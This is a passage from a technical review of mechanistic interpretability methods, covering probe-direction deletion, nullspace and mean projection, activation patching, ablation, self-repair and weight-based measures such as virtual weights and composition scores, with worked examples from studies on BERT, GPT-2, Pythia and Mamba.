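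Deleting a different direction would have removed both copies at once. The average activation is (1, 1) when y is 1 and (0, 0) when y is 0, so the difference vector Δ is (1, 1), and deleting the component along Δ turns both activations into (0, 0). For any yes-or-no feature present with probability p, the covariance between the feature and the activation is p(1 − p)Δ. Deleting the component along Δ therefore makes the covariance zero in every direction, and a linear regression can then do no better than guess the feature's average. A probe's direction usually differs from Δ. If one copy of the value is noisier than another, the probe relies mostly on the cleaner one, and a probe trained without a penalty may rely on low-variance directions that the network ignores, as Emneby and colleagues found.

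Jiang therefore also compares the variance along each probe direction with the variance along random ones. If the ratio is below three, the deletion barely changes the activations, so a small drop in accuracy is uninformative. To test whether deleting any high-variance direction would do damage, Jiang deleted random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's. In all 32 cases, this reduced the accuracy above chance by at most 0.4%, so the damage from deleting a probe direction was not just due to the amount of variance removed.

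The refit check can also mislead, because the new probe may have found a different variable that happens to match the labels. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gave Llama-3.1-8B a secret bit to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those conversations could be reading either. For one version of the instructions, a newly fitted probe and an older one both classified unseen ally conversations perfectly. On the same rival conversations, the new probe's AUROC for the true bit was 0.080 and the older probe's was 0.986. A refitted probe for depth therefore needs test strings in which depth varies independently of anything that could stand in for it, such as position.

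### Erasing everything a linear probe can read

In iterative nullspace projection, a researcher trains a linear probe, deletes its directions from the activations, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until no linear probe beats guessing the most common class. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this method to test whether a model uses a property. They erased the property from BERT's activations and measured how well BERT still predicted words from the text on both sides.

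Two controls test why erasing a property lowers accuracy. One deletes the same number of random directions, to check whether the damage comes just from losing dimensions. The other gives the model the correct labels for the erased property and retrains the last step. If accuracy returns, losing that property is enough to explain the damage.

Probes identified the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Erasing this information from the last layer did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Erasing parts of speech reduced it greatly, and across six properties, probe accuracy did not predict the size of the effect. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries earlier in the network. When they hid the words to be predicted and erased the property from one layer at a time, erasing phrase beginnings had the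 largest effect in layers 5 and 7. A feature can therefore remain readable in layers after those that use it.

Jiang applied nullspace projection to networks trained to output nesting depth and to others trained on parity, meaning whether the number of ones so far is odd. Each loss below is the share of above-chance accuracy that the projection removed. For example, a loss of 0.71 on parity would mean that a model's accuracy fell from 98% to about 64%.

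| Task and model | Directions deleted | Accuracy of a new probe (chance) | Loss | Loss, random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, four-layer transformer | 32 of 128 | not given | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Depth, four-layer transformer | 100 of 128 | 31% (9%) | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Parity, Pythia-160M | up to 256 of 768 | 54% (50%) | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Parity, Mamba-130M | up to 256 of 768 | 64% (50%) | 0.89 | 0.01 |
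| Depth, Pythia-160M | 256 of 768 | 42% (9%) | 0.92 | 0.42 |

Jiang trained Pythia and Mamba on these tasks after they had been pretrained on text. (Mamba is not a transformer. It carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention.) Deleting a single probe direction had reduced above-chance accuracy on parity by 3.6% in Pythia and 0.02% in Mamba. Erasing the larger subspace reduced it by 71% and 89%, so the models relied heavily on a feature that looked irrelevant under the simpler test. The loss varied a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia. The erasure was also incomplete in most of the pretrained models, so Jiang treats these losses as lower bounds.

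Parity shows the clearest reversal. On brackets, deleting 256 random directions from Pythia already caused a 42% drop, so much less of the 92% drop can be attributed to depth. The four-layer transformer gives better evidence about brackets because deleting 32 random directions did almost no damage.

Random subspaces are a weak control, though. Deleting 256 random directions out of 768 removes on average a third of the squared length of any feature's vector. That leaves about 82% of its length, which a yes-or-no value can easily survive. The control shows that losing 256 dimensions is not harmful in itself, but it can't show that the erased subspace contained only parity. Jiang matched variance only for single directions, so the erased subspaces may also have held more variance than the random ones.

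### How much else the erasure destroys

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, measured this side effect in BERT. When they repeated nullspace projection on three properties, deleting the same number of random directions did more damage than the projection for two of them. They then tried mean projection, which deletes the difference between each class's average activation and the average of all the others. For a yes-or-no feature, this difference is the vector Δ from the refit example.

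The table shows word accuracy after each erasure, with the result for random directions in brackets. BERT's input included the words it had to output, so its accuracy before erasure was 94.1%. The figures for nullspace projection are from Elazar and colleagues.

| Erased property | Nullspace projection | Directions | Mean projection | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 7.1% (12.3%) | 738 | 79.5% (94.0%) | 41 |
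| Detailed part of speech | 12.3% (56.5%) | 585 | 65.4% (93.9%) | 45 |
| Basic part of speech | 61.9% (89.7%) | 264 | 86.9% (94.1%) | 12 |

Nullspace projection removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions to erase grammatical relations, so the fall to 7.1% is almost no evidence of how much BERT uses them. Mean projection removed only 41 directions and reduced probes to nearly the same low accuracy, but BERT lost 15 percentage points instead of 87. When the researchers gave the labels back, accuracy returned to about 97%. LEACE, a related method that provably removes all linear information about a property, gave similar results with somewhat less damage. All three properties still mattered, but far less than the original experiment suggested.

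### How far the criticism applies

The models in Jiang's experiments had to output depth or parity, so they needed that feature and are a good test of the method. Deleting one probe direction barely affected the pretrained models on parity, even though parity was the answer. This shows that a model can need a feature and still be barely affected by the kind of deletion that Sharma and colleagues used. They also do not report refitting a probe after the deletion. Their result for depth is therefore not good evidence that their models ignore depth.

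But Jiang's results don't show that next-bracket models need depth either, because what a network represents depends on what it has to output. In a separate experiment, Jiang trained four-layer transformers on identical strings, some to output the type of the top bracket and others to output depth. On test strings that ruled out simple counting, a probe at the third layer identified the top bracket with 96% accuracy in the first group and 54% in the second (chance was 50% for both).

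The bracket results also differ from the parity ones. Deleting a single depth direction from Pythia-160M removed up to 30% of its above-chance accuracy, so this test can detect a needed depth feature in at least some networks. The loss was largest at layer 7, although probes decoded depth best at layer 11, where the loss was 19%.

In the first study, the location of the deletion is a more serious problem than the number of directions. Sharma and colleagues trained their probes on the output of the final layer and appear to have deleted the directions there too, after the lookup is over. If the models use depth to find the matching bracket, deleting depth there cannot affect the search, and the models no longer need it to name the closing bracket.

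A check in their appendix suggests that the deletion test would have missed even a feature the model certainly uses. A probe on the same activations identified the type of the top bracket with 100% accuracy, but deleting the probe's direction lowered the model's accuracy far less than masking attention did. The researchers take this as a sign that the model uses the top of the stack in its attention pattern and not in the residual stream. But after the last attention layer, the bracket type can reach the output only through the residual stream, as the patching experiment confirms, so the small effect must mean that the type survived the deletion.

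None of this affects the attention result, because masking does not depend on a probe. Its effect was about 70 times that of masking a random connection. The most likely explanation seems to be that the model uses depth to find the bracket and makes little use of depth afterwards. This fits the broad attention in the first layer, the sharp lookup in the second and the effect of editing queries and keys, but neither study tested it directly.

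### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would be to erase depth just before the second layer's attention in a model trained to predict the next bracket. Mean projection suits this because it removes at most 10 dimensions for the 11 depths from 0 to 10. A probe refitted after the erasure must fail to recover depth, and erasing random subspaces with the same dimension and variance must damage the model's predictions much less. With only 64 dimensions, the random subspaces may do too much damage, so a wider model would be better. Running the same erasure on a model trained to output depth would show whether the method can detect when a model uses depth.

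If the model searches by depth, erasing depth before the lookup should make both attention to the matching bracket and accuracy collapse. Erasing depth after the lookup should leave the closing brackets correct but make the model assign some probability to opening brackets at the maximum depth, where none can occur. Long-distance accuracy only measures whether the model predicts the right closing bracket, so the experiment also has to record the probabilities to detect this second effect.

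Changing the depth would be an even better test than erasing it. After `([{` the depth is 3, and the next closing bracket has to be `}`. If a researcher replaces the depth component at the last position with its usual value for depth 2, a model that searches by depth should attend to `[` and predict `]`. General damage to the activations would be unlikely to produce that particular error consistently.

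### Features that linear erasure cannot reach

All these erasure methods remove only information that a linear probe can decode. Suppose a network stores two independent random bits, a and b, and the feature is whether they differ. Neither bit alone is correlated with the feature, so Δ is zero and a linear method has nothing to remove. But two neurons can still compute the feature exactly, as ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a).

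Erased properties have reappeared in trained networks. When Elazar and colleagues erased basic parts of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered them to within 6 to 13 percentage points of their normal accuracy. One of Jiang's four-layer Mamba networks lost no accuracy on parity even after 23 deletions reduced a new linear probe's accuracy to 51.4%. The network presumably read parity from something that linear probes missed.

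A nonlinear probe can help test whether a feature survives linear erasure in another form only if it is applied to the activations after the erasure. Jiang found that probes with a hidden layer were at most 0.75 percentage points more accurate than linear ones at the layers of interest, but this was on intact activations, where the linear probes already scored above 99%. Methods for erasing nonlinear information exist, but in earlier work that Jiang cites, activations protected against one kind of nonlinear probe could still be read by another. If a model still works after a complete linear erasure, it doesn't need the linearly readable form of the feature at that layer, but it may still use the feature in another form.

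## Why a feature with a small ablation effect may still matter

A network can use a feature even when ablating it barely changes the output. Another component may carry the same information, later components may make up for the loss, the change may be too small to alter the output, or the feature may matter only for a later token. Further experiments can test each of these explanations.

### Patching in both directions

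Activation patching copies an activation between a run on a clean prompt, which the model completes correctly, and a run on a corrupted prompt, which changes a detail that the answer depends on. Corrupting (or noising) copies from the corrupted run into the clean run, to test whether the clean value is needed for the right answer. Restoring (or denoising) does the reverse, to test whether the clean value is enough to bring the right answer back.

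*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses two logic gates to show how different patching results can be. Each gate's output depends on two signals, A and B, which are both on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run.

| | Output is A OR B | Output is A AND B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 |
| Clean run with A corrupted | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted run with A restored | 1 | 0 |
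| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of corrupting A | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of restoring A | 1 | 0 |

The results for B are the same. With an OR, corrupting one signal shows that it isn't necessary, because the other is still on, while restoring one shows that it is sufficient. With an AND, corrupting either signal shows that it is necessary, and restoring only one shows that it isn't sufficient. Most automatic circuit searches rely on corrupting, so they cannot fully recover an OR, as *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) points out.

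Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, express the difference as an interaction between the patched activation and the rest of the network:

effect of corrupting = effect of restoring + interaction

The interaction is −1 for the OR and +1 for the AND. A negative value means the activation adds less when the rest of the network also has its clean values.

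They measured both effects for every attention head in GPT-2 small on IOI, the name-completion task. Head 9 in layer 9 copies the right name to the output. Restoring it raised the margin between the right and wrong names by 2.58 logits, the largest effect of all 144 heads. Corrupting it lowered the margin by only 0.29 logits, the twelfth-largest effect. Restoring the nine heads that help detect a repeated name did almost nothing, because the corrupted prompts had no repeated name to detect, but corrupting them lowered the margin enough to rank all nine in the top 26.

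The two effects disagree more when the prompts differ more. Across heads, their rank correlation was 0.51 when the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names, 0.92 when it only swapped the two names, and 0.996 on another task where one word changed between singular and plural.

### Removing several components together

Joint ablation is another test for redundancy. In the OR example, removing A or B alone has no effect, while removing both changes the output from 1 to 0. If two components contribute independently, the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects.

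Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found components with large gradients but small ablation effects in four-layer transformers trained to sort numbers. Removing one of these components lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing all of them at once lowered it by 43.8 points. In one network, removing them separately did no damage on average, but removing them together reduced accuracy from 73% to zero.

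Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times what the separate results predict, but that figure compares it with the average loss from ablating a single head. With three or four such heads per network, the separate losses would add up to about 11 points, so the joint loss is closer to four times the prediction. Part of this excess may come from the scoring, because a sequence counted as correct only if every number was right. The effects of ablating several heads could each be too small to cause an error but together cause one, even if no head backed up another. Measuring logits as well as accuracy would distinguish backup between heads from this effect of the scoring.

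*From Correlation to Cause* found SAE latents in GPT-2 small that fired mainly when a particular name was the right answer. Removing one lowered the margin by an average of 0.67 logits on prompts where its own name was the answer. Yet with fifteen latents removed together, the model still got 98.4% of prompts right, and its average margin fell only from 3.71 to 3.33. The study concludes that the network has redundant pathways, but redundancy probably isn't the explanation.

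However, the ten latents with individually reported effects belong to ten different names, so at most one of them should matter much on any prompt. Their separate effects add up to 6.5 logits, and each applies to about one prompt in sixteen because there were sixteen names. If the effects add, removing all ten should lower the average margin by 6.5/16, or 0.41 logits, and the actual fall was 0.39. The high accuracy isn't evidence of a backup either, since a loss of 0.67 logits is small compared with a margin of 3.7. A better test would remove several latents that carry the same name, or refit a probe to look for remaining copies.

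Joint ablation can also do less damage than expected. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the 26 heads of the known IOI circuit, the right answer's margin over the wrong one fell by 4.75 logits, but when they corrupted all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the margin by 1.44 logits when the circuit is intact but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is corrupted. A component's effect can change sign depending on which other components are ablated.

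### Self-repair

In self-repair, later components change their output after an ablation, partly compensating for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observed this in a language model with 7 billion parameters. When they replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more to the predicted token's logit. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered that logit, also lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, so self-repair did not come from training with missing components. Heimersheim and Nanda cite the paper's estimate that the compensation is about 70% of the lost effect.

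Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single heads and ordinary text, including in small Pythia models. They start from a head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through any later component. Then

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If an ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original direct effect.

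Some self-repair comes from the final normalization. If it divides the residual stream by S before the ablation and by S′ afterwards, and no other component responds, then

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream. Normalization then divides by a smaller number, S′ instead of S, which enlarges everything that remains. If the original logit is 15, S/S′ is 1.02 and the lost direct effect is 0.5, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Rescaling by 2% therefore offsets more than half the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization may account for about 30% of self-repair. Measuring the difference between two tokens' logits, as Oskin did, reduces this problem.

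### Backups and counterweights

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, tested self-repair more directly in GPT-2 small. Removing the three main heads that copy the right name lowered the IOI margin only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the main heads but froze the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by another 0.57, so the backups' response was sustaining the answer.

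One way to find backup heads is to measure each remaining head's ablation effect with the main heads present and again with them removed, then rank the heads by the increase. In a circuit with eight known backups, this method identified them with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. Across four types of mechanism, however, the rank correlation between a head's increase and how much it contributed to the repair averaged only 0.12. The method may therefore work much less well outside that circuit.

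Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the eight backups had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were working. When the main heads were removed, the effect of a fourth grew from 0.05 to 0.31 logits, and a fifth went from lowering the margin by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair often comes from components that oppose a signal all the time. Removing the signal also removes the opposition. To test this, they changed a component's activation in steps from its normal value (λ = 1) to its value on a prompt with the opposite answer (λ = −1). They then measured how much a later component contributed to the right answer at each step, and fitted a straight line:

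contribution = own + γλ

"Own" is the contribution when λ is zero. If γ is negative, the later component is a counterweight, which pushes harder against the right answer when the signal for that answer is stronger. The contribution of a backup that switches on only after a failure would instead stay flat and then rise. Of the 81 later components tested in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. In GPT-2 small, seven of ten heads in the IOI circuit fitted the line, all of them counterweights.

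How to interpret a small ablation effect depends on whether a later component was already offsetting the head or only steps in after the head is removed. Suppose a head adds 1 logit to the right answer and a counterweight subtracts 0.6 in response. Removing the head lowers the logit by 0.4, which is the head's net contribution to the intact model. If a dormant backup adds 0.6 only after the head is gone, the logit also falls by 0.4, but the head was contributing the full 1 logit, so the ablation understates its contribution by 0.6. Freezing the later component can't distinguish the two cases, because the loss is 1 in both. Changing the head's signal in steps can distinguish them, because the counterweight responds from the first step.

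Both responses can occur in one model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. As more heads were removed, the backup response grew and the suppression of copied tokens fell almost to zero.

### Activation plateaus

The size of an intervention also matters, because a model's output may stay nearly constant over a range of activations and then change abruptly. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the activations A and B from two prompts after the first layer and replaced A with

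A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α between 0 and 1. In Qwen2-0.5B, when the prompts differed only in whether the last word was "very" or "in", the output barely changed near either end and jumped in between. When the last words were "mist" and "dust", which lead to similar predictions, it changed almost linearly. Untrained models also gave nearly straight lines, while the jumps became sharper with training and with model size, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers saw similar plateaus in GPT and Pythia models, but not in Gemma.

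Gradients can miss such a jump almost entirely. Suppose the output is 1/(1 + e^(−20(α − 0.5))), which rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 as α goes from 0 to 1 and is steepest at α = 0.5. At α = 0.1 it has risen by only 0.0003. Attribution patching assumes the slope at α = 0 holds along the whole path, so it predicts a total change of 0.0009, while the actual change is nearly 1.

Mean ablation can also stop before the jump. For a yes-or-no feature that is true half the time, the mean lies halfway between the two values, at α = 0.5. If the curve is steepest at α = 0.6, mean ablation produces only 12% of the change that flipping the feature would, so a feature that controls the output can look weak.

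Janiak and colleagues moved the whole activation, which changes many features at once, so their results don't show how common plateaus are for single features. Ahmad and colleagues found nearly straight lines, which suggests that some individual components have no plateaus over their normal range. A researcher can check whether a feature has a plateau by moving it in steps from its usual value to the opposite one and recording the output at each step.

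### Features that matter for later tokens

A feature may have little effect on the next token because the model uses it later in the text. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) explain how next-token training can produce such features. They divide the training gradient into three parts, according to how each part relates to the activation at a given position and layer.

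The direct part comes from the activation's effect on the next token. The pre-cached part comes from its effect on predictions at later positions, where attention heads can read the activation. The shared part comes from paths that bypass the activation. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so learning to compute a feature where it is useful can make the model compute it at other positions where it isn't.

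The three parts add up to the full gradient. To measure each part's influence on a feature, the researchers trained a small transformer, found the feature's direction with a probe, and repeated the training with the same seed and data. At each step of the second run, they calculated how far each part moved the feature's value towards its value in the finished model.

In one toy task, the model reads random tokens and then has to output the token that most often followed "A". Recording at each random position whether the previous token was "A" helps the model produce this final output, but cannot help it predict the next random token. When the researchers blocked gradients from later positions to earlier ones, two-layer transformers could not learn the task.

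In another experiment, transformers learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares affect which moves are legal next, while others matter only later in the game. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the total influence of each part of the gradient on how the model represents the squares.

| | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
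| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For squares that don't affect the next move, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, but the other two influences are positive. This explains why probes could still read those squares better than chance, though less well than the squares that do affect the next move.

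On simple children's stories, blocking the pre-cached gradients raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, but probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about as well as before. The main exception was a feature for a token's position in the story, which seemed to depend more on pre-caching.

In a finished model, Rofin and colleagues estimate the balance by ablating a feature at one position and measuring the KL divergence it causes in each later prediction:

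Q = total change in the predictions after the next token / change in the next-token prediction

Suppose an ablation changes the next-token prediction by 0.001 nats and each of the 50 predictions after it by 0.0004 nats. The later changes add up to 0.02 nats, so Q, the ratio of the later effect to the next-token effect, is 20. A researcher who measures only the next token sees about 5% of the total effect. Q usually grows with the length of the text that follows, so comparisons between features should use the same length of following text.

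A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so it may compute a feature at positions where the feature doesn't affect any prediction. The small ablation effect at those positions is accurate, but the same feature may matter a lot elsewhere in the text.

### Large effects through a dormant pathway

The opposite error is to find a large effect from a direction the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023 for patching part of an activation. Ahmad and colleagues note that other researchers contest it.

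A model can represent a feature without using it. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 when the feature is present and −1 when it is absent, and the second is 0 on every real input, so the activation is always (1, 0) or (−1, 0). If later layers use only the second number, the output is always 0, and ablating the first number doesn't change it.

Now suppose a researcher patches only along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, copying the value from an input with the feature into one without it. The patch adds (1, 1) to the activation, which turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The feature never affects the output in normal use, but the patch changes the output from 0 to 1 because it turns variation in the feature into activity along a normally inactive pathway.

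Patching the whole activation gives (1, 0) and leaves the output at 0. Patching either number alone doesn't change the output either.

A direction can include a part the model ignores without being misleading. If the activation is (1, 1) with the feature and (−1, −1) without it, later layers can read the feature from the second number alone. Patching along the diagonal then gives an activation the model actually produces, and it changes the output just as patching only the second number does. Comparing the two patches is most important for distributed alignment search, which can reward misleading effects as well as genuine ones.

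### Measurements that separate the cases

| Possible explanation | Measurement | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Remove the suspected copies separately and together, then restore each in a corrupted run | The joint loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses, and each copy restores much of the answer |
| Dormant backup | Change the signal in steps, then freeze later components after removing it | Later components respond only once the signal is weak, and freezing them increases the loss |
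| Counterweight | Change the signal in steps | A later component's opposition shrinks in proportion from the first step |
| Plateau | Move the feature in steps to its opposite value | The output barely changes, then jumps |
| Use at later positions | Add up the changes in all later predictions | Most of the change comes after the next token |
| Dormant pathway | Patch the whole activation and each part of the direction | The large effect disappears |

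All these tests should cover more than one kind of prompt. In *From Correlation to Cause*, rewording the sentences reduced the average effect of removing a name latent from 0.89 to 0.42 logits, even though the latents still fired strongly.

Redundancy is the explanation that takes the most ablations to rule out. Testing every pair of heads in GPT-2 small takes 10,296 joint ablations, and would still miss cases where the model's answer changes only after three heads are removed. Gong and colleagues' method needs only two ablations for each remaining head, but the researcher has to choose which heads to remove first.

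## Measuring from the weights how strongly components write and read a feature

A network's weights are the same for every input, so a researcher who knows a feature's direction can use a few multiplications, without ablations, to find which components can write the feature to the residual stream and which can read it. But the weights don't show how often a component is active, and some common ways of comparing weights depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

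### Write strength and read strength

Take a neuron with input weights u, bias b and output weights w. The neuron adds

ReLU(u·x + b) w

to the residual stream x. For a feature with direction d, the neuron's read strength is u·d and its write strength is w·d. A feature with coefficient f adds f(u·d) to the neuron's input, and a neuron with activation a adds a(w·d) to the stream along d. The signs matter, because a neuron that reads a feature positively and writes it negatively partly erases it. Elhage and colleagues found neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, and suggest that these neurons free up space by deleting what earlier layers wrote.

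An attention head moves information between positions, so two numbers aren't enough to describe it. Its value matrix W_V reads from the position the head attends to, and its output matrix W_O writes to the current position. If the head attends to a position with weight A, one unit of a feature with direction d at that position adds

A e·(W_O W_V d)

to the current position's stream along another feature's direction, e. When e and d are the same, this measures how strongly the head copies the feature. The length of W_O W_V d measures how much of the feature the head passes on in any form.

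The head also reads features through its query matrix W_Q and its key matrix W_K, which determine A. A feature d at the current position and a feature e at the other position contribute

(W_Q d)·(W_K e) / √k

to the attention score for each unit of both, where k is the head's dimension (64 in GPT-2 small). How strongly a head reads a feature through its queries therefore depends on which features the keys contain. A query feature that raises the scores of all positions equally has no effect, because attention weights depend only on differences between scores. Elhage and colleagues add that these numbers are not comparable between different queries, and that there is no obviously right way to normalize them.

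Some large entries in these matrices are side effects. If one head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because separate matrices determine where it attends and what it copies. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in one-layer models.

### Virtual weights

Multiplying the output weights of one component by the input weights of a later one gives a virtual weight, which measures the first component's direct effect on the second. For two neurons, the virtual weight is a single number, the dot product w₁·u₂ of the first neuron's output weights and the second's input weights. GPT-2 small has about 620 million pairs of neurons in different layers, and a computer can calculate all their virtual weights without processing any text.

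A virtual weight adds up the write and read strengths of every feature that could pass between the two components. For perpendicular directions d₁, d₂, … that span the stream,

w₁·u₂ = (w₁·d₁)(u₂·d₁) + (w₁·d₂)(u₂·d₂) + …

The neuron in the two-feature example at the start reads "the text is in French" with a weight of 1 and "a bracket is open" with a weight of 6. Suppose an earlier neuron writes the French feature with a weight of 3 and the bracket feature with a weight of −0.5. The virtual weight between the two neurons is 3 × 1 − 0.5 × 6 = 0, so the earlier neuron has no direct effect on the later one, even though it writes two features that the later one reads. A researcher interested in one feature should look at that feature's term, not only the total.

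Virtual weights also leave out indirect effects. A component between the writing component and the reading component may read what the first wrote and pass on a changed version, or delete it.

### The composition score

For two attention heads, the virtual weight is a whole matrix. To reduce it to one number, Elhage and colleagues use

C = ‖BA‖ / (‖B‖ ‖A‖)

where A is the first head's W_O W_V and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the values of the later head, B is that head's own W_O W_V. For its queries or keys, B is the product of its query and key matrices, transposed as needed. The score lies between 0 and 1, and multiplying either matrix by a constant doesn't change it.

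Suppose the stream has two dimensions and the first head writes only along the first dimension, with A = [2 0; 0 0], where the semicolon separates the rows.

| Later head's matrix B | What it reads | BA | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3 0; 0 0] | The first dimension | [6 0; 0 0] | 6 / (3 × 2) = 1 |
| [0 3; 0 0] | The second dimension | [0 0; 0 0] | 0 |
| [3 0; 0 3] | Both equally | [6 0; 0 0] | 6 / (4.24 × 2) = 0.71 |

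The last score is exactly what chance would produce, even though it looks high. If the two matrices have random orientations in m dimensions, the average squared score is 1/m, so a typical score is 1/√m. That is 0.71 in two dimensions and 0.036 in GPT-2 small's 768. Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices with the same shapes, and report that most pairs of heads score well below that average.

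In a two-layer model without MLPs, scores were high only between one first-layer head and the keys of several second-layer heads. A software bug caused an error in the published diagram of these scores, so the individual values aren't reliable, but other evidence supports the connection between these heads. The first-layer head attends mainly to the previous token, so it can record at each position which token came before. The second-layer heads, called induction heads, use that record to find what followed the current token earlier in the text, and then copy it. They did this even on repeated sequences of random tokens.

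The composition score can easily miss a single feature. *formalizing composition*, an online post, analyses the score using singular vectors, the perpendicular directions along which a matrix reads and writes. The squared score is a weighted average of the squared cosines between the first head's write directions and the second head's read directions. Suppose two heads each have 64 equally strong directions in a 768-dimensional stream. If one direction matches perfectly and the rest overlap at random, the score is 0.039, compared with 0.036 when all of them overlap at random. A feature can therefore pass from one head to the other at full strength even though the score is barely above chance. If the feature's direction is known, multiplying it through both heads' matrices is a much more sensitive test.

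The score also has no sign, so it can't distinguish a head that copies a feature from one that suppresses it. Elhage and colleagues therefore looked at the eigenvalues of the matrix that maps input tokens through a head to output logits. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model mainly copied.

They warn that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens less likely to be repeated. For example, both eigenvalues of [3 −4; 1 −1] are 1, but the −1 on the diagonal means the second token lowers its own logit.

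### Arbitrary scales

Doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias doubles its activation, so halving its output weights at the same time leaves the neuron's function unchanged. This rescaling doubles the neuron's read strengths and halves its write strengths, so it can change a ranking of neurons by write strength alone without changing what the network computes. The product of read and write strength, (u·d)(w·e), is unaffected by the rescaling. It measures how much of feature e an active neuron writes for each unit of feature d it reads.

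The exchange isn't exact for GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that GPT-2 and Pythia use. It is exact for a head's value and output matrices, which have even more freedom. Inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between them leaves the head unchanged, so only the product W_O W_V is meaningful. GPT-2's query and key matrices have the same freedom.

Normalization adds another unknown scale. Elhage and colleagues multiply its learned weights into the matrices that read its output, leaving only the division by the size of the residual stream. That size varies with the input, so the same read weight can have very different effects on different tokens.

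Weights can also mislead when components are redundant. Elhage and colleagues note that a head may have a weight of zero for some pair of tokens just because another head already handles that pair. Overlapping feature directions can also mislead, because they create virtual weights that serve no purpose. Measuring how much virtual weights affect the loss helps to separate these from useful ones.

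### What a component writes in practice

To measure how strongly a component writes a feature on real text, a researcher can record the component's output o(x) on many tokens and calculate the contribution o(x)·d for each. The mean measures the component's average shift along the feature's direction d, and the variance measures how much that shift changes from token to token.

The two measures can rank components differently from each other and from the weights. Suppose neuron A has a write weight of 3 and an activation of 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest. Neuron B has a write weight of 0.5 and an activation of 0.8 on half of tokens and 1.2 on the other half.

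| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Write weight | 3 | 0.5 |
| Mean contribution | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| Variance of the contribution | 0.089 | 0.01 |
| Mean squared contribution | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Average contribution when A is active | 3 | 0.5 |

Neuron B contributes 17 times as much as neuron A on average, but most of its contribution is constant, so a bias could replace that part. With a linear readout, zero ablation would therefore rank B higher, while mean ablation would rank A higher.

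The write weight helps predict what happens if a neuron fires, for example on specialized text where neuron A is active much more often, or when a researcher activates it deliberately. The mean helps explain where a direction's constant offset comes from. The variance is better for finding the components that make the feature's coefficient differ between tokens.

A component's contribution may vary for reasons unrelated to the feature, so for a yes-or-no feature, a researcher can compare the component's mean contribution on tokens with and without the feature. Since the residual stream is a sum, these differences, added across all components, exactly equal the total difference along d. For instance, if the French feature's coefficient is 3 when true and −3 when false, the total difference is 6, and an MLP layer whose mean contribution differs by 4.5 supplies three quarters of it.

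Attribution applies the same idea to a later component that reads the stream. The amount that neuron 1 adds to neuron 2's input on a given token is

activation of neuron 1 × virtual weight / size of the stream

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this formula for transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing one activation. In the formula, a latent's activation depends on the text, but the product of one latent's write direction and another's read direction is fixed. The paper cites earlier research in which averaging such attributions over a dataset often gave connection strengths very different from those in the raw weights.

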